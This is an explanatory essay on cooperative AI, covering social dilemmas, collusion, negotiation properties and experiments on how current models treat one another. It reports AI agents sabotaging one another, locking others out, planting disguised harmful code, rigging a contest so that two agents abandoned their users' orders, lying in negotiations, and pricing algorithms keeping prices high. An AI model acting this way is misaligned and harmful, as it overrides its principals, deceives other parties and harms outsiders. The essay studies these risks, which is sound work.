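# Designing AI agents to cooperate, with safeguards that match the harm at stake

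## Why well-behaved AI agents can still fail together

Cooperative AI is the branch of AI research that studies how AI systems and the people who use them can reach results that leave everyone involved better off. Much of it concerns AI agents, which choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step human direction. An agent acts for a principal, which may be a person or an organisation. When agents with different principals interact, they can each do exactly what their principal asked and still produce a result that no principal would have chosen.

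Companies already use agents to negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Consumers may soon use them too. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, describes two agents settling the price of a second-hand bicycle without consulting the buyer or the seller. Before its own agents negotiate this way, the AI company Anthropic is asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

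An even more ordinary case is booking dinner on a Friday. Ruth and Owen live in the same small town. Neither has decided where to eat, and each asks an AI agent to find a good table. An agent can book one table, or it can hold a table at every restaurant in town and cancel all but one on the night. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same example and points out that an assistant could make all these bookings in minutes. Whatever Owen's agent does, Ruth is better off if hers holds every table it can, because she keeps her options open. The same is true for Owen. So both agents hold as many tables as they can, Ruth and Owen each choose from the half of the restaurants that the other's agent missed, and the restaurants start to demand deposits.

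British restaurant operators are already struggling to manage automated reservation requests, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026), and Meta has just launched its personal agent Muse in Britain. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, wonders whether a person booking by hand can still get a sought-after table. In 2024, New York regulated services that use bots to book such tables, and Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, asks what that means for the newer AI apps.

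Neither agent in the dinner story malfunctioned. AI safety researchers call an agent aligned when it acts according to the values and preferences of its principal, and both agents did. Their obedience made things worse, because a less thorough agent would have stopped after one booking. People usually stop after one because calling every restaurant in town is tedious, and many social arrangements work only because of that kind of tedium. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

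### The prisoner's dilemma

The dinner story has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Booking one table is "cooperating" and holding every table is "defecting". The numbers below measure how well each outcome serves each principal, with Ruth's number first.

| | Owen's agent cooperates | Owen's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ruth's agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

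If Owen's agent cooperates, Ruth's agent gets her 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Owen's agent defects, Ruth's agent gets her 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by one point in either case, and since the table is symmetric, the same is true for Owen's agent. So both agents defect, and each principal gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got if both had cooperated.

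An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to cooperation alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation isn't one, because either agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection (1, 1) to mutual cooperation (2, 2) is a Pareto improvement, but it requires both agents to switch.

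This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating but all are worse off if nobody cooperates. Social dilemmas are a type of mixed-motive interaction, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Ruth and Owen both want the restaurants to keep taking free bookings, but each also wants first pick.

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses a formal and somewhat wider definition from sociology that separates two reasons for defecting. "Greed" is what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, here 3 − 2 = 1. "Fear" is what it avoids losing by defecting against a defector, here 1 − 0 = 1. The prisoner's dilemma has both, but either is enough to wreck cooperation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. There is greed but no fear,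 since swerving is the better reply to a driver who won't. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch something smaller alone. A hunter who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to defect, so fear is the only obstacle. Reassurance might therefore settle a Stag Hunt, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma an agent that is sure of its partner's cooperation still gains by defecting.

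Choosing a side of the road is a different kind of problem. Two cars approach each other. If both keep left or both keep right, each driver gets 2, and if they choose differently, each gets 0. Both matching outcomes are equally good equilibria, and neither driver is tempted to cheat. The drivers only need to pick the same equilibrium, and talking is enough for that. If one announces "left", the other has every reason to believe it and keep left too. Talking alone doesn't solve Ruth and Owen's problem. Owen's agent loses nothing by promising to book a single table, and it gets 3 if Ruth's agent believes the promise and Owen's agent then breaks it.

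### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents into three modes, based on how far the agents' goals agree and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together, as when two drivers pick different sides of the road. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one copy on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would fail to coordinate on real roads, but it does illustrate how two agents that each follow a sound rule can together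 block an emergency vehicle.

Conflict is failure to reach a mutually better outcome because goals differ. It includes fighting, but also the hoarded restaurant tables and a sale that falls through. Suppose the seller of the second-hand bicycle would accept anything above £150 and the buyer would pay up to £200. Any price in between is a Pareto improvement on no sale, but neither agent knows the other's limit. The seller's agent holds out for £190, the buyer's agent won't go above £160, and the sale falls through. Neither agent is exactly being foolish, because a bold demand earns more when it works, and each agent weighed that gain against the risk of a refusal.

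Smarter agents should miscoordinate less, largely by default, because general progress improves their ability to communicate and to predict others. Hammond and colleagues don't expect the same for conflict, which stems from the agents' incentives. A more capable agent may pursue those incentives more effectively.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms people outside the arrangement. From 2017, German petrol stations widely adopted algorithms that set prices based on competitors' behaviour, the weather and past prices. Margins over the wholesale price then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, and Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted in ways that kept prices up. If the two players in the table above are petrol stations, "cooperate" means charging high prices, and 2, 2 is the good outcome for them. The table leaves out the motorists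 who pay those prices. This omission complicates any plan to make agents more cooperative in general, because whatever helps two agents keep a bargain will also help them keep one that harms the public.

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors behind these failures: information asymmetries (one agent has information that another lacks); network effects (a small change in which agents are connected alters the whole group); selection pressures (training and competition favour bad dispositions); destabilising dynamics (agents adapt to one another in feedback loops); difficulties of commitment and trust; emergent agency (a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has); and multi-agent security (interaction creates new ways to attack).

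Some of these hazards are "entirely absent when agents operate individually", according to the survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), so a developer who tests one agent at a time cannot find them. Three researchers at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI add that a proper test must bring together agents from rival laboratories, and they know of no framework that requires or even enables this. How urgent these hazards are is a matter of judgement. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced its taxonomy in February 2025, it conceded that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Agents have become much more common since then, and experiments with current models show more directly, though still in artificial settings, how they treat one another.

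### Where the field came from

The underlying puzzle is much older than AI agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games with this structure in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was interested in nuclear strategy, and Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

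In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited 14 scientists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, 200 times per pairing. In each round, a program scored 5 points for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other program's previous move. It won again in a second tournament of 63 programs, whose designers had seen the results of the first. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a pairing, but it won on total points because it drew so many opponents into long runs of cooperation.

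This result may be more famous than it deserves. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the scores from the first tournament as if the programs had played in three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time and another program won 30%, but programs that were never the first to defect took 99.7% of the victories. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reconstructed the second tournament and found that tit-for-tat won again, but that the original field was especially favourable to it. Successful programs tended to cooperate, respond to defection and forgive. So the case for tit-for-tat in particular is weak, but there is still fairly good support for the broader finding that programs playing only for their own points can end up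 cooperating when they meet repeatedly.

The modern field dates from 2020, when Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. The paper proposed cooperation as a research subject in its own right, with problems ranging from scheduling meetings to preparing for pandemics. They asked AI researchers to look beyond teams of agents with a common goal and study agents whose interests only partly align, which raises problems of trust and deception. They also warned that the skills of cooperation are closely related to those of coercion, and that a group can use them to exclude others. The paper inspired the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* page of GovAI, a research centre for AI governance.

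Clifton's research agenda, written in January of that year, starts with destructive conflict between actors whose AI is powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. One example shows how wasteful such conflict is. Two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to the second. If they instead drew lots with the same odds, the expected values would be 60 and 40, so each side would be better off by the 20 it would have lost in the war. Clifton finds two explanations most plausible for why rational parties might still fight. They may be unable to commit to honouring the lottery's result, or each may have private information about its strength and a reason to misstate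 it. AI could change both conditions, for better or worse, and Clifton adds that the losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously with the capabilities of the parties.

### The size of the harm

If every number in Ruth and Owen's table were multiplied by a million, defection would still pay, mutual defection would still be the only equilibrium, and the agents would fail in the same way. The structure of a game therefore helps to predict whether agents will fail, but it is almost no help to an engineer or a regulator judging how much the failure would matter. They also need to consider severity, which is how bad the outcome of a failure would be, counting its size, its spread and whether it can be undone. Severity includes harm to people outside the game, such as those buying fuel at the petrol pump.

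A hoarded table reservation scores low on every count because the agent can cancel it. SIPRI researchers describe much more serious cases. Agents that run laboratory equipment could miscoordinate over biosafety rules and release a dangerous pathogen, which nobody could undo. Two states' cybersecurity agents, one attacking and one defending, could each learn that aggression works best and draw their governments into an escalation that neither ordered. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but in the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms did react to one another and helped bring down the US stock market for 15 minutes, at a cost that the SIPRI researchers put at about $1 trillion. The algorithms were far simpler than today's agents, and the damage took very little time and required no malice.

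A safeguard makes a harmful failure less likely or less damaging. It can be a feature of the agent, such as a limit on how many tables it may hold, or of the setting in which the agent acts, such as a deposit. For dinner reservations, either would probably be enough, and a town might reasonably use neither. Hardly anyone would accept so little protection for the laboratory. That leaves two questions. What makes agents with different principals cooperate, given that obedience to those principals doesn't? And should the requirements on such agents tighten as the possible harm grows, or is there a good reason to hold them all to the same standard?

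## What cooperation requires of an agent

An agent can obey its principal perfectly and still be bad at making and keeping agreements. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025), by Cecilia Tilli, lists 27 properties, grouped into five clusters, that help predict how agents will get on with one another. The list grew out of a workshop with researchers from universities and industry.

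| Cluster | Properties |
|---|---|
| **Motivation** | alignment; altruism; positional preferences (such as wanting to end up ahead of others); impartiality; weight given to the future |
| **Modelling itself and others** | theory of mind (working out what others want and will do); judging who is trustworthy; self-awareness; assumptions about strangers |
| **Communication and commitment** | transparency; credibility; trustworthiness; persuasiveness; coerciveness; deception |
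| **Norms** | accountability (acting as if reputation will matter); recognising norms; complying with them; sanctioning those who break them; founding institutions |
| **Strategic skill** | goal-directedness; consistency; rationality; finding equilibria; finding Pareto improvements; assessing coalitions; exploitability |

Coerciveness is on the list because it affects how a negotiation ends. Tilli does not claim that any property is good in itself. Whether a property is good depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use the agent.

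### A negotiation over a loading bay

A bakery and a florist share a loading bay. The landlord's timetable gives the bakery the 6:00 and 8:00 slots and the florist the 7:00 and 9:00 slots. The shops may trade slots, and each leaves the trading to an AI agent. The table shows what each slot is worth to each shop per day, in pounds. Each agent knows only its own shop's row.

| | 6:00 | 7:00 | 8:00 | 9:00 |
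|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bakery** | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| **Florist** | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Under the timetable, the bakery gets 50 + 10 = 60 and the florist gets 10 + 30 = 40. If they swap 7:00 for 8:00, the bakery gets 90 and the florist gets 50. The swap is a Pareto improvement and doesn't require altruism, but there are still many ways they could miss it.

**Motivation.** Suppose the florist's agent cares only about how the florist does relative to the bakery. The florist now trails by £20 and would trail by £40 after the swap, so the agent turns the swap down, even though it would earn the florist an extra £10 a day. The bakery could offer a payment to narrow the gap. But if the bakery's agent has the same preference, the only payment both would accept is £10, which leaves the gap at £20 and gives neither agent a reason to swap. Spite is even worse. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*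 (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines it as a preference for frustrating other people's preferences for its own sake, and explains how it might lead to catastrophic conflict.

**Modelling.** The bakery's agent can't see the florist's row, but it may notice that the florist opens at ten and infer that late deliveries suit the florist. An agent with a poor theory of mind might assume that everyone wants the early slots and never suggest the swap. When an agent can't infer anything, it relies on its assumptions about strangers. It will refuse good offers if it assumes they are all cheats, or pay whatever they ask if it assumes they are all honest.

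Cooperation takes **strategic skill** because at least one agent has to look for the swap. The timetable works fairly well, so two agents that act only when something goes wrong could miss out on £40 a day for years.

**Communication.** When the bakery's agent proposes the swap, the florist's agent must decide how much to reveal. If it discloses its whole row, the bakery's agent learns that the florist would pay up to £10 to swap. If both agents disclose nothing, they may never find the swap. *CalBench* (2026) tests agents on a similar problem, in which they must fit new meetings into private calendars already filled with earlier commitments.

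The florist's agent could also lie. It could claim that giving up 7:00 costs the florist £20 a day and ask for £25. The swap is worth £30 to the bakery, so an agent that believes the claim will pay. The florist is then £35 a day better off and the bakery £5. If the bakery's agent doesn't believe the claim and the florist's agent still insists on £25, the timetable stays as it is and neither shop gains. If the bakery's agent always pays, it can expect more and more false claims, which is what Tilli means by exploitability.

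Honest agents have a related problem, because they need others to understand and believe them. In the game *Four Bridges* (2026), only some of the agents know about a deadly room. In 94% of all runs, at least one uninformed agent walked into it. Some informed agents tried to steer the others away without saying why, but this did no better than deceiving them, and only open disclosure made a difference.

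**Commitment.** On the day before Mother's Day, the florist could use the bay all morning. The bakery's two slots would be worth £200 to the florist, and the bakery would lose £90 by giving them up. On Easter Saturday, the florist's two slots would be worth £150 to the bakery, and the florist would lose £50 by giving them up. If each gives up its slots to the other on these days, the florist gains £150 overall and the bakery gains £60.

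In Britain, Mother's Day comes before Easter, so the bakery's agent has to give up its slots first, in return for a promise. By Easter, the florist's agent can save £50 by breaking that promise. A trustworthy agent would keep it anyway, and a purely calculating one might too, because the bakery would otherwise refuse next year and the florist would lose £200. But if the calculating agent values a pound next year at less than 25p today, it will break the promise. A bakery agent that expects this will refuse in March, leaving both shops worse off.

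**Norms.** The newsagent next door has unloaded newspapers in the bay at 5:00 for decades, but nobody ever wrote this down, so the booking system shows the bay as free then too. An agent that can't recognise such a custom will book the slot. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024) reports that participants in a 2024 retreat warned that AI systems might lack this "normative competence" by default, whereas emotional intelligence often helps people see how their actions affect others. The bakery's agent might also recognise the custom and ignore it, in which case the florist's agent could refuse to trade with it until it gives the slot back. Such sanctions sustain norms, according to *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course.

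### Capability and propensity

A capability is something an agent can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. The florist's agent, for example, may be able to tell a convincing lie without being inclined to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals, asks applicants to distinguish capabilities from propensities. Many experiments on deception measure only one of the two.

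In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI assistant could get its way with another. They had two assistants agree on a meeting time for their users and told one of them which tactic to use. When told to negotiate fairly, it won its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs. When told to deceive, it won the slot in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% ended without a meeting. Threats won the slot in 53.5% of runs, but up to 44.7% ended without a meeting. Persuasion won it in 36.3% of runs, and 34.9% ended without a meeting, mostly because the assistant held out when the other offered a compromise. Deception worked best, which is worrying, but the experiment didn't measure how often an assistant would deceive without being told to.

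Other experiments come closer to measuring propensity. In the negotiations in *PieArena* (2026), Grok 4 lied about 11% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro about 40%, although both are strong models. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a survival game said they would do next with what they then did. Their actions differed from their stated plans 44% of the time when they had no permission to lie, and 65% of the time when they had permission. Some agents may have changed their minds, so the rate of lying without permission was probably below 44%.

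A greater tendency to lie doesn't imply greater skill. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against one another for work, and explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more deceptive but didn't make them win more often. General ability doesn't determine how much a model lies either. *DecepEval* (2026) found that Claude models deceived more than GPT models of similar coding ability when the researchers encouraged deception.

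The same distinction applies to helpfulness. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information and tasks that each required four pieces. Asking for or sending a piece carried no penalty, and the researchers told every copy to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of what perfect play would have achieved, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%.

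To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it was able to do the work. When software made all the requests and the copies of o3 only had to reply, they reached 15%, because they withheld information from their own team for no gain. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 14% even when software answered every request, so it had trouble with the work itself. These are older models, but the method is useful because the two faults need different remedies. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information, while explicit instructions helped those that struggled with the work.

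There is also a mathematical difference. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in which an agent with capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability σ(a(θ − b)). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a determines how steeply it rises. More capability always helps. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves:

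P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

The first curve lowers the probability of success for an agent with too little of the propensity, and the second lowers it for an agent with too much, so success is likely only when θ lies between the limits l and u. The constant A makes the probability reach 1 in the middle. Suppose an agent can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is best because the expected values are $10, $15 and $5, but a very cautious agent takes the first and a reckless one takes the third.

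Trust seems to be similar. If the bakery's agent trusts too little, it never gives up its slots in March, and if it trusts too much, it pays for every cost the florist's agent invents. A developer who maximizes every "cooperative" trait would therefore get an agent that others can exploit.

### The same skills serve threats

One objection to building such agents is that the skills they need for cooperation also help them extort. The bakery's agent worked out what the florist wanted and found a swap that helped both, but it could also work out that the florist's year depends on the day before Mother's Day. Suppose the florist's slots that day are worth £300 to it, and the bakery's agent threatens to leave a van in the bay all morning unless the florist pays £250. Blocking the bay would only earn the bakery a £60 fine, so normally the florist's agent could refuse and expect the other to back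 down. But if the bakery's agent can make binding promises, which would have rescued the Easter deal, it can also bind itself to carry out the threat, and the florist is then £50 better off paying.

At the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2022 seminar *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin made the general point that skills central to cooperation can also reduce social welfare. Persuasion is another example, and so is the ability to keep a bargain, which price-fixers also need. (The next section covers how often current models collude.) Developers can't simply remove the coercive skills, because cooperation often depends on coercion, as Dafoe and colleagues point out. A legal contract works partly because each side agrees to be punished if it breaks the terms.

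One reply is Clifton and Martin's call for "differential progress", which means advancing the skills that reliably raise social welfare ahead of those that are just as useful for harm. Dafoe and colleagues suggest some candidates. An agent can ignore messages that take no effort to send if listening doesn't benefit it, so better ways to exchange them should help cooperation more than coercion. Contracts may have a similar advantage over one-sided commitments, because the bakery's agent can commit to a threat alone but needs the florist's agreement for a contract. Trusted mediators and hardware that can verify an agent's observations would favour honest agents over liars.

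I find nothing wrong with this as far as it goes, but it leaves theory of mind and sanctioning where they were.

 

The foundation admits in its course that it has no clear answer on what to develop first. It compares the problem to inventing the seat belt before anyone has seen a car crash.

Dafoe and colleagues also offer a more optimistic hypothesis, that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to benefit people overall. They argue that if everyone gets better at coercion, the gains largely cancel out, while gains in cooperation add up. *PieArena* provides slight evidence of the cancelling. A model's share of the deal rose with how much more it lied than its counterpart, so two equally good liars would have no such advantage over each other. But the argument depends on the gains being widely shared, and a florist with a cheap agent may well face a bakery with an excellent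 one.

*Cooperative AI*, a beginner's guide to the field, argues more modestly that others are developing these capabilities anyway, so somebody should study how to steer them. This is a good reason to study persuasion and threats, but a weaker reason to make agents better at them.

None of these replies protects people outside the bargain. Suppose the 5:00 slot is worth £10 to the bakery and £60 to the newsagent. If the two agents agree to take it and share the proceeds, they have cooperated successfully, but the street is £50 a day worse off. The Cooperative AI Foundation concedes in its course that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion. An engineer can't tell them apart just by looking at how well the agents work together, and has to count the newsagent's £60 as well. Outsiders could eventually include most people. The AI Safety Book's *Cooperation* warns that AI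 systems may come to prefer dealing with one another because humans take much longer to return a favour.

### Why toy games are a weak test

Tilli doubts that the obvious test of whether an agent is cooperative, having it play the prisoner's dilemma, tells us much, for four reasons. Such games are too simple to resemble real dealings. Models react to irrelevant details of wording, and their training data probably includes discussions of the famous games. Models may be too poor at pursuing goals for "cooperation" to mean anything. They may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

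*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for the third doubt. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining savings with probability p. If everyone pays a fair share of 20, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player expects to keep 40 × (1 − p), which is more than 20 whenever p is below one half. When p = 0, any payment is wasted because there is no risk of losing the savings.

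Four of the five models paid in about as much at zero risk as at any other level. Three of those four cut their payments sharply at zero risk once the prompt told them that only their own payoff mattered. Several models also correctly identified the better-paying strategy but hardly changed their behavior. In the high-risk version alone, the agents would have looked public-spirited, when most were following something closer to habit. Their cooperation was also fragile. Groups made up entirely of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but groups with one Qwen3-235B player among them reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

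The evidence on wording is more mixed. One rephrasing that kept every rule cut Grok 4.20's average payment from 35 units to 21, but it had little effect on the other four models. Smith and colleagues did little in their experiments to control for models recognising that they were being tested, which they note could make a model either better behaved or less restrained.

Tilli proposes to study the properties one at a time. Some researchers would establish how a property changes the outcome of an interaction. For example, an earlier experiment found that agents used a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Others would measure how far an agent has the property. For trustworthiness, they could have an agent make promises in dozens of unrelated settings, such as deliveries and data sharing, and vary how much the agent loses by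 keeping them. Using many settings makes it easier to separate the property from reasoning ability and from quirks of wording. Agents are also less likely to recognise an ordinary task as a test than a famous game.

This approach has weaknesses, some of which Tilli acknowledges. If the list omits an important property or defines one badly, the results may be worth little. An agent may be trustworthy in one group and not in another. The propensities of today's models come mainly from training to be helpful and harmless, so they may reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes.

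Toy games may also be more informative than this critique suggests. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open models play six economic games and then work in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Behaviour in the games predicted the quality of the reports even after the researchers controlled for general ability. Models that took more from a common pool in one game wrote reports that were less accurate, less complete and of lower quality. Other results were mixed. For example, models that made more effort in a game where the lowest effort by any player determines everyone's reward wrote more accurate but less complete reports. All the agents in a team were working towards the same report, so the study provides little evidence about agents with rival principals.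 Still, a round of all six games took a minute and a half, compared with ten minutes for a single report, which makes the games a quick first screen.

Tilli would reserve simulations for testing predictions. In the loading bay case, the prediction is that two ordinary self-interested agents will make the swap, but two agents that care only about coming out ahead of each other will not. If the second pair swaps anyway, either the researchers measured that preference badly or it matters less than they thought.

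## How current models behave towards one another

Nearly all the evidence about how current models treat one another comes from settings that researchers invented. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is the broadest study. The company put copies of its Claude models in groups of three to 80. The groups usually had somewhere to talk but no reputation system or court.

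### Miscoordination

One of the jobs needed very little coordination. Anthropic told 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each copy had the same prompt and its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and could post on a shared forum. The copies checked one another's findings, and a separate agent judged whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, other copies worked alone, each on a section of code chosen by the researchers. The group found 266 flaws, while the copies working alone found 21.

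These totals aren't a fair measure of efficiency. The group used 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), about four times the independent agents' 6.5 million. The independent agents were also told to focus on each project's core code. The group could search anywhere, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside that code. Within the core code, the group found about 5 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about 3, rates that Anthropic considers comparable.

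Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The group put in more effort but still missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so anyone who wants to find as many flaws as possible should probably use both methods. Some of the group's members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this sort of teamwork to beat uncoordinated search eventually.

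Building a computer game is harder to divide among agents than looking for flaws, because each part has to fit the others. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. To change the shared code, an agent had to submit a proposal and have it merged with everyone else's changes. In groups of 80, the two oldest models opened many proposals (876 for Sonnet 4.6 and 980 for Opus 4.6) but completed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

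Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, worked on shared files and still got its changes merged. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

Copies of a model also tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave their branches of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two projects, and they ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment.

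This matters most when the agents share something scarce. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This is Ruth and Owen's dinner problem on a larger scale, so it's arguably conflict as much as miscoordination. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

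Groups can also fail by pooling their knowledge badly. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

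*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in simulated workflows. A majority could gradually win over a group even when the moderator initially opposed it, and agents dropped plans that met the required standards once a supposed authority preferred another. Agents also did worst when their instructions were moderately vague. They could follow clear roles or improvise with almost no guidance, but with partial guidance their improvisations clashed with their assigned roles.

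Making agents trust each other more would be the wrong way to fix this. Anthropic also tested agents that relied on four scouts for information, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The newer models were better at this task, and the best of them was also better at listening to a single agent that disagreed with the rest.

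### Conflict

Anthropic based its main conflict experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. The copies didn't know about one another at first. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the computer and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's work. They also automated the attacks, so the sabotage continued without further decisions. Some agents were more hesitant. One copy of Mythos Preview noted that a lockout could harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the software unusable.

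Whether the agents reached a truce depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, which Anthropic counted only if all three agents agreed to it. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up. When the agents reached a truce, they often apologised, removed their harmful code, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

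The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of its runs one agent won by force and only then undid the lockout and negotiated. An apology afterwards may not make up for locking a person out of a computer for half an hour. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

The truces didn't necessarily serve the users either. If the agents stop and ask for help, as a sensible employee probably would, nobody gets a rewritten program until a human decides which one to have. But in several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter themselves with a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust, one of the three languages, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. After it won, the other two agents gave up on their users' orders and handed over the software.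 Two of the three users would therefore have lost what they asked for in a contest they hadn't approved.

### Reasoning and free-riding

Two 2025 studies suggested that models cooperate less when they reason, meaning that they work through intermediate steps before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a four-player public goods game. Each player keeps its points or gives them to a common project. The researchers double the gifts and divide the total equally among all four players. If a player gives 100 points, each player gets 50, so the group gains 100 but the giver loses 50. A free rider keeps its own points and still gets a share of everyone else's.

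OpenAI's GPT-4o chose to give in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When it had to work through 15 steps first, the share fell to 33%. The researchers then compared models that reason with similar ones that don't, in the public goods game and in a prisoner's dilemma, with 100 trials of each.

| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperation in public goods game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma |
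|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% |

In a single round, a player that cares only about its own points should keep them, so the reasoning models may just have been better at the game. Li and Shirado therefore also had groups play ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o then gave less and less. In groups with two of each, cooperation began near 58% and ended below 50%.

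This only partly answers the objection. The researchers told the models that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would continue, so a reasoning model had less reason to build goodwill than if it had been told that more rounds would follow. Still, the models could see what had happened in earlier rounds, and o1 did give more when it played with GPT-4o.

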